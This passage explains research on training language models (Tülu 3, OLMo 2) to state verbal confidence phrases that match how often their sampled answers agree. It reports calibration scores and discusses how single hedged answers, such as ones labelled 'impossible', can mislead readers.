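That guarantee covers only the phrases in the training data, and the trained model has to reproduce them without sampling ten answers first. To find out how well it does, the researchers compared how certain each answer sounded with how often the model's other answers agreed with it. A score of 1 means that the two match at every level of confidence, and 0.5 means that they are unrelated. GPT-5 did the judging. These are the scores for the version that works the phrase into the answer:

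| Model | Before training | Prompted to express uncertainty | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

OLMo 2 13B scored almost as well on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. A version that calculated a number instead of choosing words scored 0.81, so using words made the score only slightly worse.

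A score of 0.78 still means an average gap of 0.22 between a phrase and the confidence behind it. If the gaps for three answers were all in the same direction, the total could be off by 0.66. The trained model also used different phrases for the same answer in different samples, such as "certain", "very likely" and "quite likely" for the claim that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*.

Users normally see only one answer, so they lose much of the information in the shares. If the model's best answer is labelled "unlikely", a reader cannot tell whether there are two equally good alternatives or seven poor ones. The reader may also assume that some other answer is likely, although none has a larger share.

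The phrases at the bottom of the table are especially misleading on their own. On 932 test questions, OLMo 2 13B called its own answer "impossible" 34% of the time and "almost impossible" another 20%. In a full list, a reader could at least compare "impossible" with the phrases for other answers. By itself, saying it is impossible that someone directed a film sounds like a denial rather than a weak guess. With a table that starts at "highly improbable" instead, the score rose slightly to 0.80.

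None of the training experiments described here scored hedging words over a full set of outcomes. The evaluation of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning judged one answer at a time, and the other experiments with trained confidence used numbers. But samples from a model trained to hedge would make such a test fairly easy, since each already contains an answer and a hedging phrase.

The researchers print five sampled answers to the question of who directed *Two of Us*. The answers name four people, and the model called two of these people "unlikely", one "almost impossible" and one "somewhat doubtful". The lower bounds of these phrases total 0.8 and the upper bounds total 1.2, so this small set passes.
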